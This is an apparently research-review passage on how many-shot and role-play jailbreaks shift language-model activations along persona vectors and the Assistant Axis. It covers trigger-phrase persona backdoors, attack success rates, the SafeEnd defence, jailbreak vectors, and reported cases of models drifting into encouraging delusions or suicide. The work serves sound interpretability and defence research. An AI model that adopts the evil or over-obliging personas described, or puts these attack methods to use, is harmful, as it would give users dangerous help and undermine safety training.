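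A model in the middle of pre-training doesn't follow system prompts, so the team adapted the method. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in the other. They replaced the question with the beginning of a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation, and the model continued it.

Researchers could extract working persona vectors after about 0.22% of pre-training (roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens). Text from earlier snapshots was incoherent or didn't show the traits, so the directions may have formed even sooner. At 21 billion tokens, the model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a vague remark about producing things nobody else could. When the researchers added the evil vector, the continuation had Alex killing the competitors.

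As controls, the team steered with random directions and with vectors computed after shuffling the "evil" and "harmless" labels. The real vectors changed the trait scores three to ten times as much as the controls did, but the effects were still moderate. In the final pre-trained model, the evil vector raised the average evil score by about 13 points out of 100, from below 2.

The traits appeared at different times. Evil reached full steering strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pre-training. The directions also kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. These early vectors could still steer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the fully post-trained version, though vectors from later snapshots generally steered it more strongly.

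Post-training reduced the effect of the vectors without removing the directions. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, although its first public snapshot comes 1.4% of the way through pre-training. But evil vectors from snapshots before the 13-trillion-token mark, out of 15 trillion tokens in total, had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The evidence that early directions survive post-training is therefore weakest for evil, the trait most relevant to jailbreaks.

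The study supports one premise of the persona explanation, that a model can represent evil characters without chatbot training. It does not show whether harmful examples in a prompt lead the model to adopt such a character.

### Mapping 275 characters

A persona vector detects only the trait researchers thought to name. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a wider range of possible characters, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

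They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of 275 roles, from editors and gamers to ghosts and hive minds, and five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which produced 1,200 answers per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 answers from the default assistant by asking the same questions with no system prompt and with four prompts that told the model to behave normally.

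A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still presenting itself as an AI, or not taken it on at all. For each role, the team computed one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play, each the average activation over the answers in that category. They left out any category with fewer than ten answers, which resulted in between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

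Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main differences between the characters. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, 8 for Qwen's and 19 for Llama's. The team calls the resulting low-dimensional region "persona space".

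Persona space accounts for only part of what a model represents. The team measured activations on 18,777 assistant responses to prompts from a dataset of chatbot conversations, and the components of persona space explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. A many-shot prompt changes the subject and format of a conversation as well as the behaviour shown in it, so a large overall change in activations is by itself weak evidence of a change in character.

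The first component was similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The models have different activation spaces, so the team could not compare the directions directly. Instead, they compared how closely each role aligned with the first component in each model, and the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second component was less similar across the models. In Qwen and Llama, it ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, with a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's was different.

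The default assistant was almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On the next nine components it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was not extreme on any of them. The team repeated the analysis with persona vectors for 240 traits, and the first component again separated assistant-like traits, such as calm and conscientious, from traits that developers would discourage, such as flippant and bitter.

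### From the map to a single axis

The first component already looks like a measure of how assistant-like a model is, and some later accounts, including *Where is the Mind?* (2026), call that component the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues ended up defining the Axis more directly, as a contrast vector:

a = (average default activation) − (average of the fully role-played vectors)

At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between the contrast vector and the first component was above 0.71. The two usually behaved alike, but PCA does not guarantee that the biggest difference between characters will be how assistant-like they are. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older model the team also examined, the default assistant was not at either end of the first component. The contrast vector avoids this problem because it is defined using the default assistant.

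The Axis can fail to distinguish a harmless character from a harmful one. Suppose the default assistant has the activation (5, 0, 0), an angel has (1, 0, 3) and a demon has (1, 0, −3). The two characters average (1, 0, 0), so the Axis is (4, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) as a unit vector. The angel and the demon both have a projection of 1, which distinguishes them from the default assistant, whose projection is 5, but not from each other. Lu and colleagues found almost exactly this in Qwen. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model to a similar distance from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

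Much of the Axis also seems to come from pre-training. The team ran role-play answers written by the chatbot version of Gemma through its base model, and for each role the two versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions processed the same text. A steering experiment is more persuasive. When the researchers steered base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", they described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. The default assistant appears to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned in pre-training, and its association with being an AI probably came later.

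The Axis has other limits, several of which the team acknowledges. Their list of roles is incomplete, and a single straight line may not capture everything about the Assistant. None of the three models was a frontier model or was running as a reasoning model. After building the Axis, Lu and colleagues used it in separate experiments to track drift in conversations and to restrain models.

### Comparing the three instruments

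| Instrument | What researchers start with | What it measures | Main weakness for many-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | Activations from a large body of text, with no trait named | How active one learned feature is | The relevant character may be hard to recognise, or spread over several latents |
| Persona vector | A named trait and prompts for and against it | How far activations extend towards that trait | It misses traits nobody named and may include side effects of the prompts |
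| Assistant Axis | Default answers and answers in hundreds of roles | How close the model is to its default character | It does not identify the character that replaced the default |

These weaknesses matter most for the over-obliging assistant. An evil vector might not detect this character, and the character might stay near the default end of the Assistant Axis, because the default assistant also answers questions helpfully. A sycophancy vector or an SAE latent for excessive compliance would be more likely to detect it, though the latent would help only if it exists and someone recognises it. If a many-shot attack didn't shift activations along either the evil vector or the Assistant Axis, that would be evidence against a villain but not against an over-obliging assistant.

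Researchers have compared persona vectors and the Assistant Axis directly in a few cases. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used the persona-vector recipe to build a direction for the assistant character itself, and found a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published Assistant Axis. Part of this agreement is due to the method, because the contrasting answers came from five roles chosen at the far end of that Axis. When the researchers built both directions in other languages, the average similarity fell to 0.771 for high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 0.596 for low-resource ones.

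Latents and persona vectors agree less well. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-7B misaligned by training on risky financial advice. It used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features shared between two models. The latent most responsible for the misalignment had a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with persona directions built by Chen and colleagues' method, although no other latent had a higher similarity. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but it is small enough that the latent and the persona vector could give quite different readings for the same prompt. The paper interprets this latent as combining several kinds of misbehaviour, while earlier work had found more specialised latents with similarities close to 0.4.

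Overlap between directions also complicates steering experiments. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tests whether adding individual SAE latents moves a model along an axis between the Assistant and other personas. Adding any latent whose direction overlaps with the axis will automatically produce some movement. To estimate how much, the experimenters added random latents and fitted a line relating each one's overlap to the movement it caused. Only movement beyond what the line predicts suggests that the model's later layers treat a latent as relevant to its persona. The correction matters because role directions overlap substantially with one another, as *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) points out.

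### Evil, or following an instruction to act evil

A persona vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers, not only the trait it is named after. In the standard recipe, the model writes both sets of answers under system prompts, so the effect of having an instruction should largely cancel out. But the assistant would be kind without being told to, whereas being evil goes against its training. The vector may therefore include obeying an unwelcome instruction or playing a part, as well as evil. Filtering the answers does not remove these other differences, because the judge keeps the evil answers in which the model obeyed the system prompt.

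In the toy model, the persona vector (3, 0, 4) could be the sum of (3, 0, 0) for obeying the instruction and (0, 0, 4) for malice. If a many-shot prompt added only the malice, the projection on the villain direction would rise by 3.2 instead of 5. A prompt that only made the model more obedient would also raise the projection, as the overlapping "answer the question" direction did. The projection can therefore understate a real change of character, or rise when the character hasn't changed.

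Something similar has happened with vectors for other traits. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) suggests that vectors meant to represent different ethical theories may share a general idea of ethical justification, a request to apply some framework, or the extra text of an instruction. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a vector intended to make models favour system instructions over the user's. The vector made models follow instructions more closely regardless of who gave them, though its effects partly resembled those of random perturbations. Neither paper tested an evil vector.

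A similar dispute exists about fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts persona accounts of emergent misalignment with that of Wyse and colleagues (2025), who attribute the misalignment to increased instruction-following combined with perceived hostile intent. A persona vector that mixes evil with obedience would be a poor way to choose between these accounts.

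The best evidence that evil directions represent more than obedience to an instruction comes from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from a base model using a description of a character named Alex instead of an instruction, and these vectors could still steer the finished chatbot. So at least part of the direction seems to represent the character.

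The same team also extracted evil vectors from examples, which is closer to what a many-shot prompt provides. In one version, the model read a few short conversations in which Alex gave cruel or kind advice, then continued a new one. In another, it read sample stories, then continued a neutral scenario. The vectors from descriptions, conversations and stories could generally steer the model in all three formats, although the conversation vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. However, the cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, so moving an activation 4 units along one raises its projection on another by less than 2 units.

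The evil that a model picks up from examples may differ considerably from the evil that a description produces. The experiment used small base models and only a few examples, and Alex was a friend or colleague instead of an AI assistant, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a real many-shot attack. Researchers measuring such an attack could extract one evil vector from system prompts and another from example conversations, then check whether both lead to the same conclusion. They could also build a vector from instructions to play an odd but harmless character, such as a pirate, and see how much of the apparent shift towards evil remains after removing from the evil vector whatever it shares with this one. The Assistant Axis needs the same check, because its role-play answers came from instructions to take on a character, while its default answers did not.

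## How role-play jailbreaks move models along persona directions

In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker tells a model to play a character who would answer harmful requests. These prompts are a natural test for persona directions because they state which character the model should play. They also work well. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of a role and a harmful question on their three models. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the question. If persona directions track the character a model is playing, these prompts should move models far along them.

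### Latent #10 on real jailbreak prompts

Wang and colleagues tested this for latent #10, the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. They took 15,000 prompts from a public collection of real jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots. They used o3-mini to check whether each prompt told the model to adopt a transgressive character and described that character in detail. Many jailbreaks don't, and some instead present the request as historical research or material for a story. The team scored each prompt by the latent's highest value at any token.

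They reported how well this score separated the groups as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other. Suppose three persona jailbreaks score 9, 7 and 4, and three other jailbreaks score 5, 3 and 1. The persona jailbreak scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs with one prompt from each group, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A score unrelated to the groups would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

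Latent #10 separated persona jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is more informative because both groups contain attempts to get forbidden answers, so a latent that detected only harmful intent would separate them poorly.

The latent's highest values often fall on words with no obvious connection to misbehaviour, so it doesn't seem to be a simple detector of nasty words either. Wang and colleagues think that many of their ten latents encode properties shared across long stretches of text. One of the chat examples that most strongly activated latent #10 included an instruction to play a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law.

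Prompt length may explain part of the separation. The highest value tends to be higher in a long prompt than in a short one because a long prompt has more tokens on which a high value can occur. The judge counted only characters described in detail, which probably favoured long prompts, while Alpaca instructions are mostly short. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it shows that the latent was usually less active on the other jailbreaks than on persona jailbreaks, but not how active it was on them.

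The test also measured only the prompts, not the answers. It shows that GPT-4o represents something like a toxic character while it processes a description of one, but a model could do that and still refuse.

### An insider-trading role

Lu and colleagues tracked a role-play jailbreak through a whole conversation by projecting Qwen 3 32B's activations onto the Assistant Axis and averaging over the tokens of each reply. A higher value means the model is closer to the default assistant. In the first message, the user told the model to be an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. The projection started far from the Assistant end.

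The projection then varied with the type of question. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough of these ordinary requests, it returned to the range typical of the Assistant. The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

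The refusals matter because the return of the projection could otherwise reflect only the style of the responses. An explanation of investment research sounds like a chatbot no matter who gives it. But this is one conversation, and a passport has little to do with a broker's usual business, so the question itself may have made a refusal more likely. Asking about the passport right after the role prompt would have been a useful comparison.

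*Many Are My Names* suggests another reason for caution about the invented life story. In that study, SAE latents that help distinguish the Assistant from story text also moved the model between the Assistant and role-played personas. A fall along the Axis may therefore partly reflect a switch to writing fiction, regardless of the character's morals.

A larger experiment tested whether the projection predicts later harm. Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. Openings whose first reply projected further from the Assistant on the Axis were followed by harmful replies more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. The projection therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation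 in harm between openings.

Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while openings far from it did so only in some roles. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible without making them certain. *Where is the Mind?* similarly proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features", meaning that a model's position along one determines which of its existing behaviours are accessible.

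### Drift without an assigned role

The same team found that models can leave the Assistant end without being told to play a character. They had one model act as the user and gave the model being tested no system prompt. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated this with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one model's way of talking affected the results.

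During coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range. They drifted much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern appeared in all three models, with all three simulated users.

To find out which messages were responsible, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the projection of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position. Replies landed furthest from the Assistant when the user:

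- pressed the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanded a description of its experience
- asked for writing in a particular voice
- disclosed emotional distress.

Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept it close.

The latest message explained only about 10% of the variance in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. These influences are hard to separate, though, because messages in the same conversation resemble one another. A distressed message usually follows other distressed messages, so it also carries information about the earlier conversation.

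Large drift can end in harmful replies, even without a jailbreak. In one conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried about them. Qwen hedged at first but ended up encouraging the user's delusions, and its projection fell as the conversation went on. In another, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a user who was becoming attached to it, and eventually endorsed a statement that suggested suicide. The early replies in both conversations were cautious. These examples were chosen, though, and the users were simulated.

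Models may drift more in coding sessions than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. It did not increase steadily with session length, and summarising the earlier session to save space did not reliably remove it. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual assistant manner. These findings concern behaviour, so they don't show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

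The user's language can also lower the projection. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* measured Qwen3-32B's answers in 31 languages with no role assigned. On the English Axis, answers in every other language were further from the Assistant end than the English answers, and the gap was generally larger for languages that are rarer on the web. Comparing a Swahili jailbreak with an English baseline would therefore show a shift even if the jailbreak had no effect, so the baseline has to match the jailbreak in everything except the part being tested.

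### Evil projections in successful jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues measured distance from the default assistant, while Su and colleagues used an evil persona vector in Qwen2.5-14B to measure movement towards a named bad character. Su and colleagues trained two versions of the model. They fine-tuned one on evil answers to ordinary health questions. They trained the other to switch persona when a question began with a trigger phrase, using 500 evil answers to questions with the phrase and 500 normal answers to the same questions without it.

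They then attacked the models with "persona-aligned" prompts, which describe an outlook that suits the trait, such as contempt for moral rules, but don't use the usual role-play wording or ask the model to ignore its safety training. An answer counted as a success only if it contained harmful content that someone could act on, so agreeing to help was not enough. They also fine-tuned versions for two other traits, sycophancy and hallucination (confidently making things up), and tested every version on 100 harmful requests.

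| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the trait | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unmodified | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on the trait | 81% | 45% | 81% |

In the evil version of Qwen, replies to persona-aligned prompts that succeeded had much higher projections on the evil vector than replies to direct harmful requests that failed. In the persona-switching version, projections were high for replies to successful attacks with the trigger and stayed near the baseline for replies to failed requests without it. Su and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks activate the evil character and don't just produce superficial compliance.

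The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for ordinary models, because the same prompts almost never worked on the unmodified models. The attack therefore depended on a character that fine-tuning had already strengthened. The experiment shows that a prompt can bring out such a character, but it doesn't show whether a prompt can create the same state in a model without that training, which is the question that matters for many-shot jailbreaking.

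The hallucinating version of Qwen also gave harmful help as often as the evil version, so compliance does not require malice. Training on any of these characters might weaken refusals in general, or a model that disregards accuracy might also disregard harm. Either way, a high compliance rate is weak evidence of which character, if any, is responsible.

### Where to take the reading

The content of the replies could also confound the comparison, because the team averaged the projections over the tokens of each reply. The activation at each token reflects the text so far, including what the model has just written. Successful attacks produce harmful text and failed ones mostly produce refusals, so their projections could differ even if the prompts had left the model in the same state.

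In the toy model from earlier, suppose a persona-aligned prompt and a direct request both give a villain projection of 1.4 just before the reply begins. By chance, the model answers the first and refuses the second. If the harmful answer averages 5 over its tokens and the refusal averages 1, the measured difference is 4, even though both prompts moved the model equally. Su and colleagues also found that higher evil projections went with higher evil scores from the judge. This result has the same problem, because both measurements came from the same replies.

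The experiment allowed a better comparison. Persona-aligned prompts succeeded on 81% of requests in the evil version of Qwen and failed on 19%. Comparing the model's activations just before the reply in those successes and failures would have kept the framing constant and excluded the content of the answer.

*Persona Matters* computes persona vectors from three possible places: the average over the prompt, the average over the reply and the last token of the prompt. At the last prompt token, the model has not written anything yet, so the reply's text cannot affect the activations. But most persona vectors come from averages over replies, so they may be a poor fit for activations at that one position. Measuring there would also miss a character that emerges a few words into the answer.

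Another solution is to use the same reply after each prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception, paired the same factual statement with either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The researchers supplied the statement instead of letting the model write it, and excluded its last five tokens so that their detector could not learn from whether the statement turned out to be true. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to supply the same neutral opening words after each prompt and compare the projections on those words.

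Lu and colleagues' two-turn experiment avoids the problem in a third way, by measuring the model's reply to an unrelated question before the harmful one is asked. Its correlations are moderate, but harmful answers can't have caused them, because the model had not yet begun to give any. They are therefore better evidence that a persona shift comes before compliance than Su and colleagues' larger contrast is.

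None of these solutions rules out the possibility that a measure is responding to the prompt's wording. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that deception detectors can give false alarms on villainous personas and role-play framing even when the text is honest. *Neural Transparency* reports that persona vector scores rose with the strength, on a five-level scale, of the trait written into the system prompt, although the relationship was weak for hallucination. A good measure of character should rise this way, but so would a measure of how often the prompt mentions the trait.

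Gupta and colleagues also point out that averaging over a whole reply can hide a signal confined to a few words, and that many studies report results for only one choice of tokens. If a shift appears at the last prompt token, on fixed opening words and in the model's own reply, it is much less likely to be a side effect of which tokens the researchers measured.

### From assigned roles to many examples

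Many-shot prompts show an assistant complying but don't assign it a character. According to *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, research on the internal mechanisms has typically studied general task learning, induced personas or direct control of activations. Findings about role-play therefore don't apply directly to harmful examples.

OpenAI's result is mild evidence against the simple explanation that every successful jailbreak works by bringing out the toxic persona. OpenAI used a judge to identify prompts with instructions to adopt a character described in detail. An ordinary many-shot prompt has no such instructions, so it would fall into the group of other jailbreaks, on which latent #10 was less active. If the simple explanation were right, the difference between the groups would probably be smaller.

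The evidence is only mild because that group mixes many techniques, and a fictional frame may have little in common with 256 worked examples. Under the persona selection model, a language model could also infer a character from behaviour alone, and latent #10 might miss that character.

A high value of latent #10 on a many-shot prompt would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's scoring rule takes the highest value anywhere in the prompt, so the score might reflect only the most toxic example.

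The drift results support the persona explanation a little more, because they show that a conversation can move a model a long way from its default character without naming another one. The absence of an assigned role therefore doesn't rule out a persona shift. But the conversations that caused the most drift were about feelings and the nature of the model, while practical how-to requests tended to keep models near the Assistant end, and many harmful examples are written as practical instructions.

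The harmful content of a many-shot prompt may therefore move the model away from the Assistant, while the prompt's instructional form counteracts that shift. A lower projection than for harmless instructions of the same length would be fairly strong evidence of a change in character, but an equal projection could mean that the two effects cancelled out.

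## How activations shift as harmful examples accumulate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked activations on real many-shot prompts. As they placed more harmful examples before a harmful request, the activation moved steadily towards the region that harmless requests occupy. They interpret this movement as a temporary kind of fine-tuning, and they based a defence called SafeEnd on the idea. (This is not the team that introduced persona vectors, although both papers have a first author called Chen.)

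This measurement bears more directly on how many-shot jailbreaks work than the role-play experiments do. However, the team measured movement along axes that reflect perceived harm or refusal, not character, so a further calculation is needed to find how much of the movement is a change of persona.

### One request after 1 to 16 examples

The team kept the final harmful request the same and put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful question-and-answer pairs before it. They recorded the activation at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To plot the results, they ran PCA on activations from a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts that had no examples before them, kept two components as axes, and projected the many-shot activations onto them.

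With one example, the activations clustered among those of harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the clusters lay progressively closer to the benign side, where the activations for 16 examples formed a separate cluster. Both models showed this pattern.

The plot shows the order of the clusters but little about the distances between them. The paper doesn't report coordinates or the layer, and it doesn't plot the request without any examples. The first example might cause the largest shift, since it turns a single question into a dialogue. The team describes the drift as near-linear and suggests that each example adds a small, consistent displacement. If so, because the number of examples doubles from one cluster to the next, the gaps between clusters should also double, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8. Evenly spaced clusters would mean that each new example shifts the activations less than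 the one before.

It is also unclear how far the activation has to move before the model complies. The drift measurements stop at 16 examples, while the attack rates in the paper start at 32.

The format of the examples may also have contributed. Every harmful question opened with the same three words, and every answer was a bulleted list of instructions. The team standardised the examples to reduce noise, but this meant that each added example showed the model more of one rigid format as well as more harm. Format alone can have a large effect on refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused. Telling the model to answer with a single letter cut a proxy for the probability of refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. With the prompt's role sentence but not that instruction, the proxy was between 0.34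 and 0.52. A many-shot prompt contains no such instruction, but its examples may establish a format just as firmly.

### Harmfulness, refusal and character

The plot's axes could represent whether a prompt is harmful or whether the model refuses it, because the model usually refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones. Chen and colleagues treat the plot as a map of harmful and benign regions, which assumes the first.

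Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that what activations show depends on the token at which they are measured. Prompts for chat models include a few formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. The team compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. They focused mainly on the models' mistakes, such as accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

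When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the prompt they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to represent mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly refusal at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

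A steering test supported the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model produce a refusal without changing its assessment of the request.

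If Chen and colleagues' "final token" is the last token of the whole prompt, the drift in their plot probably reflects a change in refusal, and so partly restates that the attack succeeded. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem with earlier jailbreak studies, noting that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless prompts at that position simply because the model accepts both. The drift is still informative because it is gradual, which suggests that refusal weakens bit by bit before the model complies.

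Refusal would weaken under both the persona and the task explanation, so neither interpretation identifies a character. The two axes also leave out most of the activation. In the toy model with three-number activations, a move of 5 units along the villain direction, (3, 0, 4), would appear on a plot of the first two numbers as a move of 3 units to the right. So would a move of 3 units along the "answer the question" direction, (3, 0, 0).

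*NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a tool for inspecting jailbreaks and addresses a similar problem, which is that the main components from PCA may not be the ones that matter for safety. The tool therefore uses a harmfulness direction as one axis. For the other, it removes that direction from the activations and uses the main component of what remains. Researchers could replace the second axis with a persona direction to see whether the clusters also move along it.

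### Do the examples act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift with a theory of in-context learning in which reading examples has nearly the same effect as training on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on N harmful examples changes the model's parameters from Θ₀ to

Θ_harm = Θ₀ − α Σ ∇L(example i)

Here L is the loss, which falls as the model gives the harmful answer a higher probability. Its gradient ∇L is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it makes the harmful answer more likely. The learning rate α scales the change.

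A many-shot prompt leaves the parameters alone, but it changes the input to each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token after attention has brought in information from earlier ones. The same output could come from the original input if the MLP's weights were slightly different. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the examples as a series of small, temporary weight changes. They then approximate the resulting shift in the request's activation Z:

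ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇L(example i)

The step size η plays the part of a learning rate, and ∇Z shows how the activation responds to changes in the parameters.

This formula divides the sum by N, so it doesn't predict a shift that grows with N. If each example contributes 2 units in the same direction, the predicted shift is 2 units after one example and still 2 (32/16) after 16. If the contributions vary, more examples make the average steadier but not larger. The shift would grow only if η increased with N, and the paper doesn't derive such an increase. The formula for ordinary fine-tuning doesn't divide its sum by N, so it does predict growth.

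An earlier step in the argument also has a gap. Chen and colleagues define the new activation as the one the model would produce after a gradient step on the harmful examples, and then expand that definition. The expansion describes the effect of a small amount of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that reading the examples has the same effect. Their formula for the temporary weight changes doesn't show this either, because it contains no loss and would apply to any text in the prompt, such as a recipe. The expansion also assumes a small change, while the observed drift crosses from one cluster to another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is an approximation and omits details of the architecture and safety training.

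Evidence from real fine-tuning offers little support for the theory. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its internal measure of their harmfulness hardly changed, and the researchers report similar results for its representation of refusal. If many-shot prompts cause a large shift on either measure, they may work differently from this kind of training. The two studies used different models and measurements, so a more direct test would be to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on the same 16 examples and check whether the request's activation moves in the same direction as when the examples are in the prompt.

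Even a successful test would not distinguish between the persona and task explanations, because fine-tuning can teach a model a format as well as a character. A steady drift in activations would also fit a Bayesian account, such as the one in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026).

### A defence that works for unclear reasons

SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange after the harmful request, with a question about bypassing security checks and a short refusal. According to the theory, this exchange acts as a training step in the opposite direction. With 32 harmful examples, SafeEnd reduced the attack's success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. A rival defence that inserts ten safety examples into the prompt reduced Llama's rate only to 55%.

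However, the proposed mechanism cannot be right as written. The team's formula adds a "safe" shift to the harmful shift at the request itself. Llama and Qwen are causal transformers, in which the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so text after the request cannot change the request's own activations. It can only affect later tokens, including those where the reply begins.

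In Llama, the safety exchange worked best at the end of the prompt, where it reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2%, compared with 42.5% in the middle of the examples and 58% at the start. This is consistent with the model mainly imitating the latest answer it had seen, but imitation alone can't explain why the exchange barely affected harmless requests. Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. The exchange may remind the model to refuse harmful requests in particular. Measuring activations where the reply begins, with and without the exchange, would show whether it reverses the drift there.

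The attack success rates without the defence are also inconsistent. In the main results, Qwen's rate on HarmBench is 39.5% with 32 examples, but in the section on longer prompts it rises from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. Llama's rate is 63.5% with 32 examples in the main results, but in the later section it peaks at 63.5% with 64. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that the defence works, because the drop with SafeEnd is so large, but the figures are not reliable enough to relate the size of the drift to compliance.

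### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed the shift separately for each kind of jailbreak and looked for what the shifts had in common. They covered a wide range of attacks, including role-play, odd writing styles, fictional framing and near-gibberish strings. For each harmful request, they took the activation at the last token of the instruction with the jailbreak and subtracted the activation without it. The average difference for one kind of jailbreak is its jailbreak vector.

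In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different kinds of attack had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66, even though the prompts had little in common. Subtracting the vector for one kind of attack usually stopped the others. For example, the vector from gibberish strings stopped every previously successful attack tested in two Vicuna models and Qwen1.5 14B, including role-play attacks with evil characters. An earlier version of the paper, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), showed that adding the vectors could make a model comply with harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt. In Vicuna 13B, adding them made 34% to 83% of the answers harmful, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector.

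The gibberish strings don't describe a character, so their result is evidence against the idea that the shared part of these shifts represents a character in the prompt. A role-play prompt could still cause a persona shift, and subtracting something else the attack needs, such as a loss of refusal, could be enough to stop the attack.

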